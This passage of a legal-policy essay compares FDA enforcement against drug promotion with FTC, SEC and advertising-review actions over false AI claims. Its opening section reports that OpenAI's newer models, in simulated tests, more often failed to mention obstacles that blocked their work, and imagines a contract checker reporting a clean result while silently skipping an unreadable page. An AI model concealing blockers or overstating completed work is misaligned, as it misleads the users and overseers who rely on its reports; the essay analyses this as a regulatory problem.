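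### Obstacles the system leaves out

A system can also mislead a user without stating any confidence, by reporting a job as finished when something stopped it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reported that the new models did about as well as their predecessor on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception." Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

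The tests were simulated, so they don't show how often customers encounter the problem. They do show that the problem can be worse in a newer, more capable model than in an older one, and that a vendor can reduce it with instructions. Now that OpenAI has published these findings, it is difficult to call the omission an unforeseeable limitation.

Suppose a shopkeeper photographs a nine-page lease, but the last photo is too blurred to read. An AI lease checker reviews the other eight pages and reports "No risky clauses found," though page nine contains a personal guarantee. The report may be true of the pages the checker read, and a calibration test would miss the problem because the checker gave no confidence figure for a clause it had not read. Under the FTC's deception standard, the fact that the checker did not read page nine is highly material, because the shopkeeper will sign based on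 the report.

The vendor could use ordinary software, rather than the language model, to compare the number of pages uploaded with the number read and print "8 of 9 pages reviewed; page 9 unreadable" above the result, whatever the model wrote underneath. The vendor could test this by uploading a few hundred contracts with a page blurred or removed and counting how many of the reports mention the problem.

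## The enforcement record for drugs and for AI

The FDA's letters about drug promotion carry no fines, and the agency has sent very few in some years. The large penalties came from cases brought by prosecutors and company insiders, who could show that illegal promotion had cost public health programs money. The FTC began its campaign against false AI claims in 2024 without that advantage, and many of its cases have ended in small payments or none.

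### From letters to criminal charges

The FDA's mildest tool is the untitled letter, which tells a company which statements the agency considers misleading and asks the company to stop making them. For more serious violations, the FDA sends a warning letter, which threatens further action if the company doesn't correct them promptly. The agency posts both kinds online. Neither is a court ruling, and a company can dispute the letter in its reply.

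In April 2026 the FDA sent Incyte an untitled letter about the website for Niktimvo, a drug for a transplant complication in which donated cells attack the patient's body. The website told patients that "75% of people (59 out of 79) experienced a response." According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026), the FDA objected that all 59 responses were partial. The page defined partial and complete responses, but the agency thought the definitions didn't correct the impression the figure gave. The contract checker's vendor would do something similar if it counted a clause as "found" whenever the program flagged the page containing it.

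If letters don't work, the Justice Department can ask a federal court for an injunction ordering the company to stop, or for a seizure, in which marshals take the misbranded stock. Seizure suits a warehouse full of fake remedies, but it is a poor response to a misleading commercial for a cancer drug because patients would lose the drug.

Selling a misbranded drug is also a crime. For a misdemeanor, prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone intended to break the law or knew about the violation. The crime becomes a felony if the seller meant to defraud or mislead, or has a previous conviction. Executives can be personally guilty if they had the authority to prevent the violation, a rule the Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Park* (1975). In 2007 three executives of the company behind OxyContin pleaded guilty to misdemeanors after the company promoted the painkiller as less addictive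 than its rivals.

A court can fine a company up to twice what it gained from the crime. A conviction can also bar the company from selling to Medicare and Medicaid, the government health programs for older and poorer Americans. Few large drug companies could survive being barred, and the government has been reluctant to bar companies whose drugs patients need. When Pfizer settled in 2009, the guilty plea came from a subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn, and Pfizer kept selling to both programs.

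### Whistleblowers

Much of the money in drug cases comes through the False Claims Act, which Congress passed during the Civil War to punish suppliers who cheated the army. Anyone who knowingly causes a false bill to reach the federal government owes three times the loss, plus a penalty for each bill. The law applies to drug promotion because Medicaid generally pays only for uses that the FDA has approved or that certain reference books support. If a company persuades doctors to prescribe its drug for some other use, pharmacies will bill Medicaid for prescriptions it doesn't cover, and prosecutors can argue that the company caused those false bills.

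A private person can file the suit on the government's behalf. The court keeps it secret while the Justice Department decides whether to join. If the department joins, the whistleblower usually receives 15% to 25% of the recovery, and otherwise 25% to 30%.

Whistleblower lawsuits can expose promotion that advertisement reviews miss. Sales representatives often promote unapproved uses in conversations that FDA reviewers never hear. David Franklin, a scientist, witnessed such conversations while visiting doctors for the drug company Warner-Lambert for a few months in 1996. He sued over the company's promotion of Neurontin, an epilepsy drug, and received about $24.6 million when the case settled in 2004.

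### Four drug settlements

| Settlement | Main conduct | Amount | Sales, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner-Lambert (Neurontin), 2004 | Promoted an add-on epilepsy drug for bipolar disorder, pain, migraine and other unapproved uses | $430 million, including a $240 million criminal fine | About $2.7 billion for Neurontin in 2003 |
| Pfizer, 2009 | Promoted Bextra, a painkiller, for uses and doses the FDA had refused on safety grounds; civil claims over three other drugs | $2.3 billion, of which $1.3 billion was criminal | About $48 billion for the whole company in 2008 |
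| GlaxoSmithKline, 2012 | Promoted Paxil for children and Wellbutrin for weight loss and other uses; failed to give the FDA safety data on Avandia, a diabetes drug | $3 billion, of which $1 billion was criminal | About $28 billion for the three drugs over the years in question |
| Johnson & Johnson, 2013 | Promoted Risperdal, an antipsychotic, for elderly patients with dementia; civil claims over other drugs and kickbacks | $2.2 billion, of which $485 million was criminal | About $4.5 billion for Risperdal in 2007 |

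The Paxil case is the closest to the AI disputes. Prosecutors alleged that GlaxoSmithKline had helped prepare and circulate a journal article falsely claiming that a trial showed Paxil worked in depressed adolescents. An AI developer that published a favorable paper about a test its model had failed would be making the same kind of claim. But the FDA would normally hold the drug trial's data, while no agency holds the developer's.

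All four sums were large, but the companies' sales were much larger. Warner-Lambert paid the equivalent of about two months of Neurontin sales, and Pfizer paid about seventeen days of its revenue. A company that considers only profit will break the law if its expected gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. GlaxoSmithKline's $3 billion was about 11% of its sales of the three drugs. If it kept 80 cents of each dollar as profit, the penalty equaled its profit on $3.75 billion of sales, or about 13% of the total. The illegal promotion would have been profitable if it produced more than that share of sales. If the company had expected only an even chance of getting caught, the threshold would have been about 7%. These figures are rough, because the settlement also covered other drugs and nobody outside the company knows how many prescriptions the promotion caused.

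Some evidence suggests that the penalties didn't deter much. Michael Loucks, a federal prosecutor, pointed out in 2009 that Pfizer, which had bought Warner-Lambert in 2000, was illegally promoting Bextra while it negotiated the Neurontin settlement. *False Claims Act Prosecution Did Not Deter Off-Label Drug Use in the Case of Neurontin* (Kesselheim, Darby and colleagues, 2011) is weaker evidence about how companies behaved afterward, because it measures what doctors prescribed. A doctor who has given Neurontin for pain since 1999 may keep prescribing it after the promotion stops and the manufacturer pays a fine.

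Free speech rulings make the later record harder to interpret. Citeline's *FDA Off-Label Citations Disappear In Post-Caronia Enforcement Letters* reported that the FDA had cited off-label promotion in a third to a half of its letters in earlier years, but in none during the four months after the *Caronia* decision of December 2012. A fall in prosecutions after that date could mean that companies behaved better or that the government became more cautious.

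### The letter counts

In September 2025 the FDA said that it used to send more than a hundred warning letters a year, but had sent only one in 2023 and none in 2024. Those figures leave out untitled letters. Hall Render's *A Turning Point for OPDP* (2025), a law firm's commentary, counts both kinds and reports that the FDA's drug promotion office sent five letters in each of those years, which is still very few.

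| Year | Letters to manufacturers about drug promotion |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | 5 |
| 2025 | 74 |
| 2026, to late July | 21 |

The count for 2025 includes two letters from a separate FDA office for biologic medicines, and the others cover the drug promotion office alone.

Almost all of the 2025 increase came on September 9. King & Spalding's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) records only five letters to manufacturers before that date, and eMarketer's *FDA Drug Ad Enforcement Surged in 2025* (2026) reports that the FDA issued 61 that day. The FDA also sent 58 warning letters that day over advertising for compounded weight-loss and erectile dysfunction drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves and the FDA doesn't approve. Over the whole year, it sent more than 200 letters about drug promotion to all kinds of sellers, the highest total in nearly 25 years. Thousands of other companies received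 a general notice to remove misleading advertisements.

The FDA did this under powers it already had, and drug companies were already sending it their advertisements, so the counts mostly measure how willing the agency was to act. Letter counts also can't support the FDA's claim that misleading advertisements were rare when it sent a hundred warning letters a year, since an agency that sends many letters may be finding many violations.

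Of the 74 letters, 42 concerned television advertisements. King & Spalding found that most objections to how companies presented risks were about things like small type and distracting images, including dancing and "romantic meetups," rather than missing risks. Two warning letters went much further, criticizing Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk over a 42-minute Oprah Winfrey program about weight loss that featured company executives and doctors who had received funding from the companies. Neither company sponsored the program, and the doctors seemed to be speaking for themselves, but the FDA attributed their statements to the manufacturers. If regulators treated AI the same way, a developer could be held responsible for what a paid adviser said in praise of its model on a podcast.

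The FDA has kept sending letters in 2026, but they have been milder. Covington counted ten untitled letters and no warning letters from the drug promotion office in the second quarter. One went to Pfizer, whose Facebook advertisements for a lymphoma drug didn't mention that it must not be taken with a particular chemotherapy drug because of the danger to the lungs. The FDA also wrote to Arcutis about a morning television segment in which the gymnast Simone Biles discussed the benefits of the company's skin drug but not its risks, according to RAPS's *FDA hands Arcutis an untitled letter for Good Morning America segment*.

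Levy and Koblitz (2026), in *OPDP Issues Its 20th and 21st Untitled Letters for 2026 (yawn)*, think the agency is producing "filler." One of their examples is a letter about a video suggesting that patients could use an inhaled antibiotic "in the car" or "anywhere," although the drug's instructions call for good lighting and a stable surface. The lawyers doubt that anyone would rely on the video alone, and they wonder whether so many letters have lost their effect. Their argument is reasonable, though a patient who did follow the video could spill a dose in a moving car. It would be more useful to know whether a smaller share of drug advertisements breaks the rules than before September 2025, which we can't learn by counting letters.

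### Operation AI Comply

The FTC launched Operation AI Comply on September 25, 2024, with five cases. Benesch's *One Year In, FTC's "Operation AI Comply" Continues Under New Administration* (2025) describes three against sellers of online-store schemes, who used AI to make familiar promises of easy money sound new. The other two were against DoNotPay, over its "robot lawyer," and Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce customer reviews. The FTC has brought many more cases since then.

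| Company | Claim the FTC challenged | Money |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | The software was a "robot lawyer" | $193,000 |
| Evolv | Its scanners would detect all weapons | None announced |
| IntelliVision | Its facial recognition had no gender or racial bias | None announced |
| accessiBe | Its plug-in made any website meet accessibility standards | $1 million |
| Workado | Its AI-text detector was 98 percent accurate | None |
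| Cox Media and two partners | Their AI found customers by listening to conversations | $930,000 |
| FBA Machine | AI would help run profitable online stores | Judgment of over $15.7 million, partly suspended |
| Click Profit | Advanced AI would help run profitable online stores | Judgments of $20.9 million, partly suspended |
| Air AI | Buyers of its AI services would earn substantial sums | Judgment of $18 million, $50,000 payable |

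Evolv's AI-powered security scanners were in more than 800 schools when the FTC brought its case against the company in November 2024. According to the FTC, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. Officials then made the system more sensitive and got a 50% false alarm rate. If that means half of the people without weapons set off the alarm, staff at a school of 1,000 students would have to search about 500 of them every morning. The contract checker's vendor faces the same trade-off between misses and false alarms.

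The settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting its accuracy and lets certain schools cancel contracts they signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The cancellations could have cost Evolv more than a modest fine. Commissioner Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but opposed the right to cancel.

IntelliVision claimed to have trained its facial recognition software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them with software. It also alleged that IntelliVision lacked evidence for its claim of "zero gender or racial bias." The FTC's final order bars the company from claiming that the software is accurate or unbiased without competent and reliable testing. The order is quite specific for a substantiation order, since it requires testing as the evidence and covers differences in performance between groups of people.

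accessiBe had claimed more than a product can easily deliver on every website, and it also disguised paid reviews as independent ones. The FTC order requires evidence before it can claim again that its automated products make any website compliant.

Cox Media told small businesses that its "Active Listening" service could find customers in real time from conversations that smart devices had overheard. According to *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (Keys, 2026), the FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and instead resold email lists from data brokers at a large markup. Cox did not admit wrongdoing and said it had relied on marketing materials from an outside vendor, MindSift, which also had to pay. A company that supplied the contract checker to resellers could therefore be liable for the brochure it wrote for them.

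The penalties in the table are poorly targeted if the aim is to discourage false claims of competence. The six companies at the top of the table paid about $2.1 million in total, roughly 0.07% of GlaxoSmithKline's settlement. The large judgments are all against sellers of business opportunities, and most of that money will probably never be paid. The FTC accepted $50,000 from Air AI's operators, less than 0.3% of the judgment, because they couldn't pay the rest.

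Much of this pattern comes from the law. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC couldn't use the court procedure it had long relied on to recover consumers' money for deception in general. The FTC can still seek refunds in court when a seller breaks a specific FTC rule, such as the Business Opportunity Rule, which covers schemes that promise buyers an income. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Ascend Capventures Inc* (Midpage, 2025), it used that rule against Ascend, one of its original online-store defendants, which allegedly took at least $25 million from customers. No such rule covers false accuracy figures, so a company that invents a figure usually risks only a negotiated settlement, with civil penalties if it breaks the resulting order.

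A permanent ban may deter people who move from one scheme to the next more than a judgment they can't pay, because it shuts them out of the trade. Ascend, Click Profit and Air AI all accepted bans from the business opportunity trade. The FTC also required Click Profit's operators to surrender cash, real estate and personal property. A ban would make little sense for a company like Workado, whose product had honest uses and whose mistake was to advertise a number it couldn't support.

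### The order the FTC withdrew

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review all its final orders and its investigations from the previous administration, and to change or withdraw any that "unduly burden AI innovation" (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2026). The review covered more than a dozen orders, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025).

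The FTC withdrew the Rytr order on December 22, 2025. The original complaint alleged that Rytr's tool for quickly writing customer reviews gave dishonest users the means to deceive people, not that Rytr had exaggerated what its software could do. The settlement banned Rytr from offering any such service. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, two commissioners concluded that the complaint didn't describe a violation. They noted that it identified no published false review. Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint didn't allege that Rytr knew, or should have known, that they would use them illegally. The order quotes Chairman Ferguson's earlier objection that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and printers.

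This is close to the FDA's position that a drug company doesn't intend an off-label use merely because it knows doctors prescribe the drug that way. The comparison with pencils is too generous to Rytr, because a pencil company doesn't offer a feature for writing reviews. But the total ban was also hard to justify, since an honest customer might want help drafting a real review.

The withdrawal has little effect on claims of competence. The commissioners wrote that the FTC would continue to act against companies that deceive people about what their AI can do, and cited DoNotPay as an example. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this a dual approach, with less action over what a product can do and continued action over false statements about it. The votes fit that reading. The FTC was divided over Rytr from the start, but it voted unanimously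 on Evolv, IntelliVision, accessiBe, Click Profit, Air AI and Cox, under chairs from both parties.

The firm also notes that the FTC has reopened and withdrawn a final order on its own initiative only one or two other times in the past two decades. This withdrawal should worry anyone who hopes to build AI law out of settlements, because it shows that a later commission can undo one without a court considering it. Companies now know this can happen, so one that dislikes its order has a reason to ask the FTC to withdraw it.

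### Investors and advertising rivals

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, treats exaggeration about AI as securities fraud. In March 2024 it settled its first two cases of "AI washing," or overstating a company's use of AI. Delphia, an investment adviser, had claimed to use its clients' data in its AI when it didn't, and Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor." Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

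In a later and more serious case, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, in April 2025 with deceiving investors who had put in more than $40 million. They alleged that the app's AI completed almost no purchases by itself and that workers in the Philippines filled in the orders by hand. Investors' losses are easier to add up than a shopkeeper's, and securities law lets prosecutors bring criminal charges. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, reports that shareholders have also brought several class actions against public companies this year over exaggerated AI claims. Investor law protects people who buy shares in the contract checker's vendor but does not help the shopkeeper.

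The advertising industry's own review body, the National Advertising Division (NAD), examines advertisements after complaints from competitors or on its own initiative. Its decisions have no legal force, but it can refer a company to the FTC for refusing to cooperate. Fleischaker identifies three recurring problems in the NAD's AI cases, and each has an example involving a very large company.

- *Premature availability.* Apple advertised its Apple Intelligence features as "Available Now" when some of them hadn't been released. In April 2025 NAD recommended that it change or drop the claim, and found that its small print wasn't a sufficient correction.
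- *Staged demonstrations.* A Google video from 2023 seemed to show its Gemini model responding instantly to speech and live video. Google had used still images and written prompts and shortened the delays. It stopped promoting the video while NAD was reviewing it.
- *Unmeasured productivity gains.* Microsoft claimed gains from its Copilot assistant on the basis of a survey in which between 67% and 75% of users said they were more productive. In June 2025 NAD found that the survey showed what users felt, which isn't the same as how much more they got done.

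Under the Copilot decision, if the contract checker's vendor surveyed 200 shopkeepers and 150 said they signed contracts with more confidence, the vendor could report that 75% felt more confident. It couldn't claim that the program made them safer, because people who trust a program that misses clauses will feel confident too.

NAD can move quickly because it doesn't have to prove a violation in court and because rivals detect many of the problems. Rivals know the products well and have a commercial reason to complain, but not about faults their own products share. If every maker of contract software leaves out its product's false alarm rate, none is likely to raise the subject.

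### How the two systems compare

| | Drug promotion | AI claims |
|---|---|---|
| Who detects violations | FDA reviewers, who receive the advertisements; company insiders; doctors and rivals | Customers, journalists, outside testers and rivals |
| Who proves them | The FDA compares the advertisement with the label; prosecutors or whistleblowers prove larger cases in court | The FTC must work out what the claim means and show that it misled people or lacked evidence |
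| Size of the penalty | Nothing for a letter; $430 million to $3 billion in the four settlements | From nothing to about $1 million for claims about performance; up to about $21 million, mostly uncollectable, for money-making schemes |
| Companies reached | The largest manufacturers, as well as small online sellers | Mostly small vendors; a few very large companies through NAD |

Drug enforcement starts with the promotional materials that companies must file with the FDA when they first use them. In a March 2026 letter, the FDA cited the maker of Lucemyra, a drug for opioid withdrawal, for not submitting its webpage, separately from its complaint about what the page claimed. The FTC receives no such filings for AI, so it has to find claims some other way, which is hard when they are made in sales calls, private pitches to small businesses or chatbot replies.

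Filing can accomplish little if regulators don't review what they receive. The FDA has a full archive of promotional material but sends only five letters a year. Levy and Koblitz noticed that the video about using the inhaler in a car had a reference number from 2022, which suggests that it was in use for about four years before the FDA objected. The agency now uses AI to screen advertisements, which could shorten the delay. A filing rule for AI vendors would probably be worth having only if an agency had both the software to screen the filings and the staff to follow up on what it found.

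Drug enforcers can also show that a public payer lost money. Medicaid records each prescription it buys, so prosecutors can count the prescriptions for an unapproved use, add up the cost and triple it. No one keeps such a record for a thousand shopkeepers who relied on an AI contract checker and signed bad leases. Each lost a different amount, and many will never connect the loss to the checker.

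The False Claims Act isn't limited to drugs, however, so it could apply if the federal government bought the program. Suppose an agency paid $1.2 million for the contract checker because of the advertised 99%, and an engineer at the vendor knew that the company had never tested it on the kinds of contract the agency signs. If the engineer sued and the government won, the vendor would owe $3.6 million plus a penalty for each invoice. The engineer would receive 15% to 25% of the $3.6 million, or $540,000 to $900,000. If the vendor earned the $1.2 million from shopkeepers instead, the Act would give the engineer nothing for speaking up, and the FTC might settle without any payment. This suggests that AI vendors' false claims may be easier to punish when made to the government than when made to the public, although the public is less able to check them.

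The power to withhold approval also matters because it lets the government object to the promotion of an unapproved use without showing that the product fails at it. The government could object to the promotion of Neurontin for migraine without showing that the drug failed to help migraine patients, and the same was true of the medical software marketed for predicting falls. The FTC, with no approval to rely on, has to show that a claim was false or that the vendor had inadequate evidence for it. Inadequate evidence is far easier to show when the vendor tested nothing, as was roughly the case in most actions so far. It would be much harder to show against a vendor with a poor test and a good lawyer.

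### The largest developers

None of the companies in the FTC's table develops a leading general-purpose model. The agency came closest to such a developer with a September 2025 inquiry into how Alphabet, Meta, Snap, OpenAI and others assess the risks to children who use chatbots as companions. That inquiry concerned safety rather than advertised ability, and Benesch reported a month later that the FTC had filed no complaint. The FTC's proposed policy statement of July 2026 quotes the marketing of leading developers, but it is not an enforcement action.

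Drug enforcement reached some of the largest companies in the industry, including Pfizer, GlaxoSmithKline and Johnson & Johnson. AI enforcement has not, for several possible reasons. Large developers employ lawyers who check advertisements, and they publish test results that small vendors often lack, so they may break the law less often. Their boldest statements also tend to be vague, which makes them easier to defend as puffery. Large developers could also afford years of litigation, which gives an agency that wants quick orders a reason to pursue companies that will settle.

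Politics may have played a part. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s AI Plan Urges Lighter Touch by FTC in Win for Microsoft* (2025) reported that Microsoft stood to gain from the White House's call for restraint in AI investigations. But that call can't explain the whole pattern, since the first wave of cases under the previous administration also targeted small companies.

The NAD decisions are the best evidence that large companies made questionable advertising claims. NAD, an outside reviewer, questioned advertising by Apple, Google and Microsoft, and two of the claims, about availability and productivity, were specific enough for a buyer to rely on. Apple and Microsoft disagreed with parts of the findings but agreed to follow the recommendations. They paid nothing, and no regulator ordered them to hold better evidence for future claims.

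## Free speech limits on policing claims

When the FTC orders a company like Workado to stop advertising an accuracy figure, it is restricting speech, and the First Amendment limits how far it can go. Advertising has had this protection only since 1976, when the Supreme Court struck down a Virginia law that barred pharmacists from advertising prescription drug prices. Courts protect advertising less than political or artistic speech, partly because it has more potential to deceive, but they have still overturned several government actions over drug promotion on free speech grounds.

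### Central Hudson and Zauderer

New York once banned electric utilities from running advertisements that encouraged people to use electricity. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down the ban and set out a test for restrictions on commercial speech:

1. The speech must concern a lawful activity and must not be misleading. If it fails this step, the government may ban it.
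2. The government must have a substantial interest in restricting it.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest to a material degree.
4. The restriction must not be more extensive than necessary.

The government has to justify a restriction on commercial speech. In *Central Hudson* (1980), New York failed the fourth step of the test, which requires that a restriction be no broader than necessary. Saving energy was a good reason to act, but the state's ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities also covered advertisements for equipment that would have saved electricity.

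A rule that requires a company to add a fact usually faces an easier test than one that restricts what it says. The test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing fact, holding that a state can compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a seller's services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. In the same decision, the Court refused to let Ohio punish the lawyer for an accurate drawing in the advertisement.

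If the speech isn't commercial, neither test applies. Courts then generally use strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly tailored rule, and few restrictions on the content of speech survive it.

### From Washington Legal Foundation to Amarin

In the 1990s the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, challenged FDA policies that limited how drug companies could give doctors journal articles about unapproved uses or support medical courses that discussed them. The FDA argued that courts should apply only limited free speech scrutiny in an industry it regulated so extensively. *Back to first principles* (Bennett, Jiménez and colleagues, 2015) recounts that a federal district judge disagreed. The judge held that a claim isn't misleading merely because the FDA hasn't approved the use it describes, and that the restrictions failed the fourth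 step. On appeal, the FDA said the provisions were only a safe harbor, describing conduct it wouldn't prosecute, and in 2000 the appeals court vacated the ruling because there was nothing left to decide.

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) concerned a Vermont law about pharmacy records that showed which doctors prescribed which drugs. Drug companies used the records to plan sales visits. Vermont barred the companies from using them for marketing without the doctor's consent but let researchers use them. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it disfavored one kind of message, marketing, from one kind of speaker, drug companies. The Court called for "heightened" scrutiny of such laws but didn't say exactly how strict it should be, since Vermont's law failed even the *Central Hudson* test.

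A year later an appeals court applied that reasoning to off-label promotion. Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem, a sedative whose active ingredient, GHB, is known as a date rape drug. The FDA had approved it only for certain patients with narcolepsy, and its label carried a boxed warning that its safety had not been established in patients under 16. In October 2005 a doctor working with federal investigators posed as a customer and recorded Caronia agreeing that the drug could be used for muscle disorders, chronic pain and fatigue, and calling it "a very safe drug." A jury convicted Caronia of misdemeanor conspiracy, and the judge sentenced him to a year's probation and 100 hours of community service.

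Two of the three Second Circuit judges in *United States v. Caronia* vacated the conviction. The government said it had used the recordings only as evidence of what use Caronia was selling the drug for. The majority didn't believe this, because prosecutors had highlighted the promotion more than forty times in their closing arguments and the trial judge had told the jury that sales representatives may not promote off-label uses. The majority then applied the *Central Hudson* test. It reasoned that the speech passed the first step because off-label prescribing is lawful and promoting it isn't inherently misleading. The government had a substantial interest in drug safety and in the approval process, but the ban didn't directly advance that interest, because doctors could still prescribe Xyrem off-label and anyone except the manufacturer could recommend that they do so. The majority also thought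 the government had less restrictive options, including better warnings, caps on off-label prescriptions, and banning an especially dangerous off-label use outright.

The third step of this reasoning is the weakest. Even if doctors can prescribe as they like, the restriction can still push companies to run trials of new uses. The court also treated the promotion as truthful because the government hadn't prosecuted it as false, even though it described a drug with a boxed warning about breathing problems, coma and death as "a very safe drug". The court limited its holding to truthful promotion of lawful off-label uses of approved drugs.

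Amarin Pharma relied on the *Caronia* ruling to sue the FDA before the agency could prosecute it. The FDA had approved its drug Vascepa for patients with very high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, and the company wanted to tell doctors about a trial in patients with less extreme but still high levels. The FDA largely conceded that the proposed statements were truthful. The judge's order, summarized in *Amarin Pharma, Inc. et al v. United States Food & Drug Administration* (2015), declared that truthful, non-misleading speech about the unapproved use couldn't be the basis of a misbranding prosecution. The judge also made some changes to Amarin's combination of statements and disclosures and declared the result truthful, in effect editing a drug promotion, which is normally the FDA's job. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

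### Promotion as evidence of intended use

Later courts have mostly let the FDA treat promotion as evidence of intended use. The leading example is the First Circuit's *United States v. Facteau* (2023). William Facteau and Patrick Fabian were executives at Acclarent, which had clearance to sell a small balloon that kept the sinuses open after surgery and released salt water. They marketed it for delivering a steroid, and Acclarent had sized the balloon's pores so that the steroid would seep out over about two weeks. The judge fined Facteau $1 million and Fabian $500,000. Washington Legal Foundation's notice *United States v. Facteau* (2023) reports that the jury found no false or misleading statements and acquitted both men of every charge that required an intent to defraud. The foundation, which had sued the FDA in the 1990s, supported the defendants.

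The First Circuit affirmed the convictions, relying on *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), in which the Supreme Court let prosecutors use a defendant's words to prove a racial motive for an assault. By the same logic, an executive's sales pitch can help show what a device is for. The First Circuit distinguished *Caronia* because the prosecutors in the Acclarent case also had internal planning documents and the balloon's design as evidence, and because the trial judge had told jurors not to convict "based solely on truthful, non-misleading statements." Federal appeals courts in Washington and Chicago had reached similar conclusions about using speech as evidence, and in 2016 the Second Circuit noted that *Caronia* had left this theory open.

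Lawyers disagree about how much these cases have weakened the ban on off-label promotion. Klasmeier, who represented a group of drug and device companies, thinks the ban is eroding. His *FDA, Medical Communications, and Intended Use* argues that the FDA's 2021 intended use rule conflicts with a decade of court decisions because it lets the agency use even accurate scientific speech as evidence of a product's intended use. The government's record gives this view some support. Tyler's *U.S. v. Facteau* describes the convictions in that case as following a string of government losses going back more than fifteen years.

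In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Constitutional Scholar Explains How First Amendment Applies to Drug and Device Promotion*, David Vladeck, a law professor who once ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, calls *Caronia* and *Amarin* outliers. He says that the crime is the sale, and that *Caronia* might have gone the other way if the defendant had been the company. He calls *Amarin* a "unicorn" because the FDA had already allowed similar claims for nonprescription products with the same active ingredient.

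Vladeck is probably right about what prosecutors can prove in court, and the industry's lawyers are right that the government can no longer safely treat truthful promotion as an offense in itself. Even in *Facteau*, the judge instructed the jury that it is not one. Facteau also argued on free speech grounds that the FDA's safe harbors favor some messages over others. He hadn't raised this at trial, so the First Circuit checked only for an obvious error and left the argument largely unexamined.

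Most AI vendors face no equivalent of the FDA's evidence theory. Selling the contract checker for leases is legal, so advertising it for that use is not evidence of an offense unless the advertisement is deceptive. Regulators of most AI products therefore have to defend speech restrictions under *Central Hudson*, a test the FDA can often avoid.

### False figures and narrow tests

If the contract checker's vendor advertises that the tool finds 99% of risky clauses in leases when its lease test found 60%, the claim fails the first step, and the government can ban it without weighing alternatives. The same is probably true of a figure the vendor never tested, because the appeals court in the POM Wonderful case accepted the FTC's view that unsupported claims mislead buyers.

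A regulator couldn't treat AI claims as misleading just because it hadn't reviewed them. The judge in the Washington Legal Foundation case rejected that argument about drug claims, and it would be weaker for AI, since no agency has set up a review for vendors to go through. The regulator would have to show that a particular claim misleads.

A true figure from a narrow test is harder to restrict. "Found 495 of 500 risky clauses in supply contracts" is accurate, and a ban on printing it would have to pass all four steps of the *Central Hudson* test. So would a rule barring vendors from citing a benchmark in advertisements until they have tested the product with real users. The government could show a substantial interest, because good scores often don't carry over to real use. But it would struggle at the fourth step, because it could instead require the vendor to state what the test covered.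 A rule requiring disclosure of the type of contract, the product version and the date would probably survive.

The audience also affects the result. In *Caronia* the court assumed that doctors can judge truthful information for themselves, as the Supreme Court had in *Sorrell*. That assumption is much more plausible for a law firm than for a shopkeeper, so the government could require fuller disclosure when a vendor sells to the public. It still couldn't easily stop vendors from giving shopkeepers an accurate figure just because they might misread it, since the Supreme Court is particularly suspicious of rules that keep people uninformed for their own good.

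### Research papers and system cards

A research paper by an AI developer may get much more First Amendment protection than an advertisement containing the same number. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Supreme Court found that three factors together strongly supported treating a condom maker's informational pamphlets as commercial speech: the pamphlets were advertisements, they referred to a particular product, and the company had an economic reason for mailing them.

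A paper in which the contract checker's engineers describe their test method, report the 20% false alarm rate and invite criticism is not an advertisement, although it names the product and may help sell it. Courts have treated scientific expression as central to First Amendment protection. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), the Second Circuit rejected a drug company's false advertising claims over a rival's journal article because the article drew a contested scientific conclusion from accurately described data. The court applied the same rule to marketing that repeated the article's conclusions. An AI vendor could therefore have some protection even when it quotes its own paper on a sales page, if the quotation is accurate and the paper describes its data honestly.

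A system card falls between scientific speech and promotion. Much of it is technical, but customers use it to choose a product, and developers publish it on launch day. A court might treat a section on sabotage experiments as science and a chart comparing the model with its rivals as promotion.

Bennett and colleagues, who worked for Johnson & Johnson and for a law firm, propose a formal version of this distinction for drugs. Their three categories run from scientific exchange, which the FDA would regulate least, to core promotion, which it would regulate most. The idea is reasonable, but companies are good at moving promotion into the least regulated category. Xyrem's maker didn't let sales representatives answer questions about off-label use, yet it paid doctors to give promotional talks and let them answer the same questions. An AI developer could do something similar by paying a professor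 to present its benchmark results. Courts would probably uphold a rule requiring the professor to disclose the payment, but probably not one requiring an agency to approve the talk first.

### Required error rates

A rule requiring the contract checker's vendor to print "wrongly flagged 600 of 3,000 harmless clauses" beside its 99% figure would have a good chance of surviving a challenge under *Zauderer*, because the statement is factual, comes from the vendor's own test, and corrects a half-truth about the product. The vendor would have a stronger objection to a notice calling its product "unreliable," because that is a judgment. It might also object to having to disclose its rate of "severe" errors if experts disagree about what counts as severe.

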